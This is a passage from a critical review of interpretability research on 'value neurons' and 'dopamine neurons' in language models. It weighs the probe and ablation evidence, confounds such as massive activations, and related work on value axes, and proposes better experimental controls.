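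Williams uses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's distinction between value signals that guide a choice now and those that update what the system will do later. A language model could well have the first kind, such as an estimate of whether a proof is going well, which would help it decide whether to start again. The second kind could exist at run time only for learning within a conversation, as when a model sees that its first answer was wrong and tries something else. Williams accepts that a model might have an internal signal for this, but finds no evidence of one in the maze experiment.

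### Looking for value neurons

Xu and colleagues don't derive their hypothesis from biology. They have two arguments, which they offer as motivation rather than proof. The first starts from an ideal agent in reinforcement learning, whose probability of taking action a in situation s satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ.

Q is the expected reward after taking the action, V is the value of the situation, and τ sets how random the agent's choices are. They infer that a capable model may implicitly encode value. But the equation only requires the difference between Q and V. If τ is 0.1, an agent choosing between actions worth 0.9 and 0.8 will pick the better one 73% of the time, and so will an agent choosing between actions worth 0.2 and 0.1. The equation therefore allows an agent to choose well without representing how likely it is to succeed.

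Their other argument is that, under superposition, common and important features tend to get dedicated representations. This is a reason to expect a dedicated direction for value, but not to expect that direction to line up with a few coordinates.

That matters because Xu and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of the hidden state, which is the residual stream at a given layer. As discussed earlier, a single coordinate of this kind is unlikely to have a meaning of its own.

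To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, to estimate value from the model's hidden state. Value here is the chance that the model's answer will be correct. They used temporal-difference learning, which moves the probe's prediction at each token closer to its prediction at the next token, and its last prediction closer to the actual result. They then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

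The researchers ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. The probe predicted about as well with 1% of the coordinates as with all of them. That is about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they used for most interventions. The result held in several layers of Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and for coding and instruction-following as well as mathematics.

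This shows that a few coordinates are enough to predict value, but not that the others lack the information. If value is spread over the whole hidden state, many different sets of 36 coordinates might predict it. The obvious check is to train a new probe on a random 1% of coordinates, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing this.

The predictions are also only modestly accurate. AUC, the accuracy measure, is the chance that the probe scores a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons averaged 0.67. An earlier probe that uses the full hidden state averaged 0.60, and asking the model for its confidence averaged 0.52. But question length alone averaged 0.62, and it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks for the smallest Qwen model. Xu and colleagues also used the number of coordinates that worked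 best in each case, which may inflate their method's scores. At the end of the model's answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

### Removing the value neurons

In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
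|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The same number of coordinates is removed in every column. The next-token probe is a useful control because it has the same design as the value probe but was trained to predict text instead of success. Wanda is a pruning method based on both weights and activity.

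Xu and colleagues checked whether the damage was specific to reward by removing the layer-2 value neurons and comparing reasoning with factual recall. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school mathematics problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. On factual recall, it rose from 42.6% to 46.2% in one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% in another.

These controls rule out that removing any 36 coordinates would break the model, but not that removing these particular ones does general damage. A mathematics solution may run to hundreds of tokens, while stating a fact takes only a few. If the ablation gave each token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, it would spoil 39% of 500-token answers but only 0.5% of five-token answers. A better control would be a long task that doesn't require judging one's own progress, such as copying out a long passage.

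A language model can also depend on a small group of units that have nothing to do with reward. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone neurons" whose removal makes a language model collapse completely, whereas removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights only degrades its performance.

Xu and colleagues overstate what their ablations show when they conclude that the experiments "confirm" a specific tie to reward. They are more accurate when they describe the experiments themselves, calling them preliminary and saying that value neurons "might be" related to reward.

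### Dopamine neurons and guided search

For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs. At each break, they had the model finish the solution several times and used the share of correct endings as the value. If three of ten endings are correct before a paragraph and eight of ten after it, the paragraph's error is about +0.5. The researchers then trained a second probe to predict this error from the model's average activity during the paragraph, using only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction.

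Again, a small fraction of coordinates predicted about as well as all of them. But averaged over all layers, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks, and it fell to 0.15 when the researchers included errors as small as 0.1. Their clearest examples come from one coordinate, number 1,517 in layer 5, which peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

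A coordinate that only tracked the quality of the current step would behave in much the same way. A dopamine response counts as a prediction error because the same juice stops causing a burst once the animal expects it. The equivalent test would put the same good step into two solutions, one already almost certain to succeed and one not. A prediction-error signal should be much stronger in the second.

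Xu and colleagues also found that removing value neurons from earlier layers changed the peaks and dips of coordinate 1,517, while removing random coordinates barely changed them. They take this as a sign that value and dopamine neurons work together. However, they removed 20% of the coordinates in this experiment, not 1%, and followed only one dopamine neuron.

The dopamine probe is useful for guiding search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidate continuations, and the search program kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the best alternative, which scores each candidate by the model's estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on the school mathematics problems. But an outside program reads the signal and makes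 the choice, so the result doesn't show that the model itself uses the signal.

### Unstable selection

Xu and colleagues name two possible confounds. One is that a probe might select different neurons when trained on different solutions from the same model. If ten coordinates carry nearly the same information, a probe can weight any of them and predict equally well.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found this problem in a re-test of so-called hallucination neurons. It confirms that small sets of units predict false answers and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random units does. But the selected units were representatives of larger correlated groups, and no unit was selected for all three question datasets.

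The value neurons look somewhat more stable than that. The top 1% in the base Qwen model and in a version tuned by reinforcement learning share about 16 of 36 coordinates, when chance would give fewer than one. This suggests reinforcement learning didn't create most of the pattern. Still, more than half the set changed between two closely related models, and coordinates could be stable for reasons unrelated to value.

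Stability alone doesn't show that a feature affects how a model performs a task. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied features that distinguished a Qwen model tuned on mathematics from its base model. The features reappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis from different starting points, but removing them had no detectable effect beyond that of removing random features of similar magnitude.

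### Massive activations

The other confound is overlap with coordinates that have extremely large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In one Llama model, they occur in just two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values barely change with the input, so they act as a built-in constant that the model needs, partly by drawing attention to those tokens.

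Massive activations could produce several of Xu and colleagues' results. A coordinate with huge activity can dominate the probe's sums, so removing most other coordinates would make little difference. Its position is fixed, so it would probably appear in related models too. Setting it to zero would also remove something the model depends on for reasons unrelated to success.

However, the next-token probe used the same hidden states but selected almost entirely different coordinates, and removing those did no harm. If probes simply favored large activations, both should have selected the same coordinates. Xu and colleagues also tested massive activations directly. Zeroing them in layer 2 left accuracy at 76.0%, while zeroing the value neurons there cut it to 37.0%.

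That control is weaker than it looks, because massive activations appear only from a certain layer onwards. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced them to a single input coordinate of one feed-forward block. When this coordinate passes a certain level, the block's output grows roughly with its square. If layer 2 comes before that block, zeroing the largest activations there would miss the massive ones, while a set of 36 value neurons might happen to include the coordinate that triggers them. Xu and colleagues don't report checking this. They didn't repeat the control in layer 3, where removing the neurons selected by Wanda also did serious damage, or in layer 5, where removing value neurons did the most damage.

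A better control would replace each value neuron's activity with its average instead of zero, using separate averages for the few tokens where massive activations occur. This keeps the constant part of the activity but removes whatever varies between problems, including any information about value. If accuracy recovers, the damage came from losing the constant part. If it still collapses, massive activations aren't the explanation, and the next comparison should be with random coordinates whose activity is equally large and variable. Both tests need to cover every layer in the ablation table.

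Massive activations may not explain the effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test, which splits each feature's contribution into a part along the direction where activity varies most and a part perpendicular to that direction. For the 50 most important features in another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the whole contributions one at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.5. Removing only the perpendicular parts raised it by 5.1, and removing only the parts along that direction raised it by 0.3.

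Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the interventions, but they don't give its results.

### Directions for value

Other researchers have looked for value along directions instead of single coordinates. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They compared Qwen3-8B's activity just before and just after a player who had already worked out the rule first satisfied it in a new paragraph. The average difference gave them a "value axis".

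On hard mathematics problems, activity along this axis was higher when the model said its answer was correct, and it dropped when the model changed its mind partway through. When Jiang and colleagues increased the activity along the axis, the model became more likely to say that its solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. Decreasing it had the opposite effect. When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, increasing the activity made the model less likely to say "yes", so the axis doesn't simply make the model say yes.

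This is better evidence of use than a collapse in accuracy, because the behaviour changed in the direction the interpretation predicts. It suggests that whether the model persists depends on its estimate of success. The axis doesn't seem to represent how desirable something is, though, because raising it on one option in a user's list didn't make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one model, and they warn that the axis may contain quirks of the game they built it from.

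In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) ran the experiment that Williams discusses, training models to walk through a maze of emotionally neutral emojis, some of which brought reward and some punishment. Rewarded and punished paths shifted the models' activity in almost opposite directions. Adding the punishment direction caused backtracking, refusals and low confidence on unrelated tasks, even in models that had never seen the maze. The effects largely persisted when the team replaced reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples. The direction therefore predates the reward and doesn't depend on it.

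Williams also reviews work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in model activity that tracks which of two tasks a model prefers. Pushing activity along this direction changed the choices of one Gemma model but not those of a larger Qwen model. Removing it left the Gemma model's normal choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most part of how the model chooses. Ren and colleagues found that models were more likely to end conversations they tended to rate as unhappy. As Williams points out, a model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might do the same.

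Neuroscience parallels of this kind often weaken under stricter tests. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) audits three of them in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Only one, a map of places in the world, appeared in every model. An apparent code for the size of numbers came from biased selection, and an apparent separation of language from other abilities disappeared when the researchers resampled the data and changed the method of choosing units.

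### Information, use and reward

To call something a reward system is to make three claims: that the model contains information about its chances of success, that it uses this information, and that the information drives learning.

The evidence for "value" neurons is good. Probes predict success in several model families, and their predictions improve after the model has written its answer. It is less clear how much of this signal the model learned, because some questions are visibly harder than others and a probe could pick that up from the wording. Running the same probe on an untrained model would show how much of the prediction depends only on the question's wording.

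The second claim has reasonable support for the value axis in Qwen3-8B, but not yet for Xu and colleagues' value neurons. Zeroing the neurons shows that the model depends on something in those coordinates. To show that it depends on the value information they carry, researchers would have to raise and lower the neurons' activity by realistic amounts and check that confidence and persistence change accordingly. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step.

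Nobody has shown that any of these signals drives learning, as dopamine does. Xu and colleagues say that their terms are an analogy based on what the neurons predict and don't establish a biological correspondence. The hidden-rule game could test this. In Jiang and colleagues' conversations, another model wrote the player's moves from a script, so Qwen itself wasn't learning the rule. If Qwen played the game, researchers could hold the supposed dopamine signal at its average whenever feedback arrived. If the signal drives learning, the model should still interpret the +1s and −1s correctly but stop improving from one paragraph to the next.
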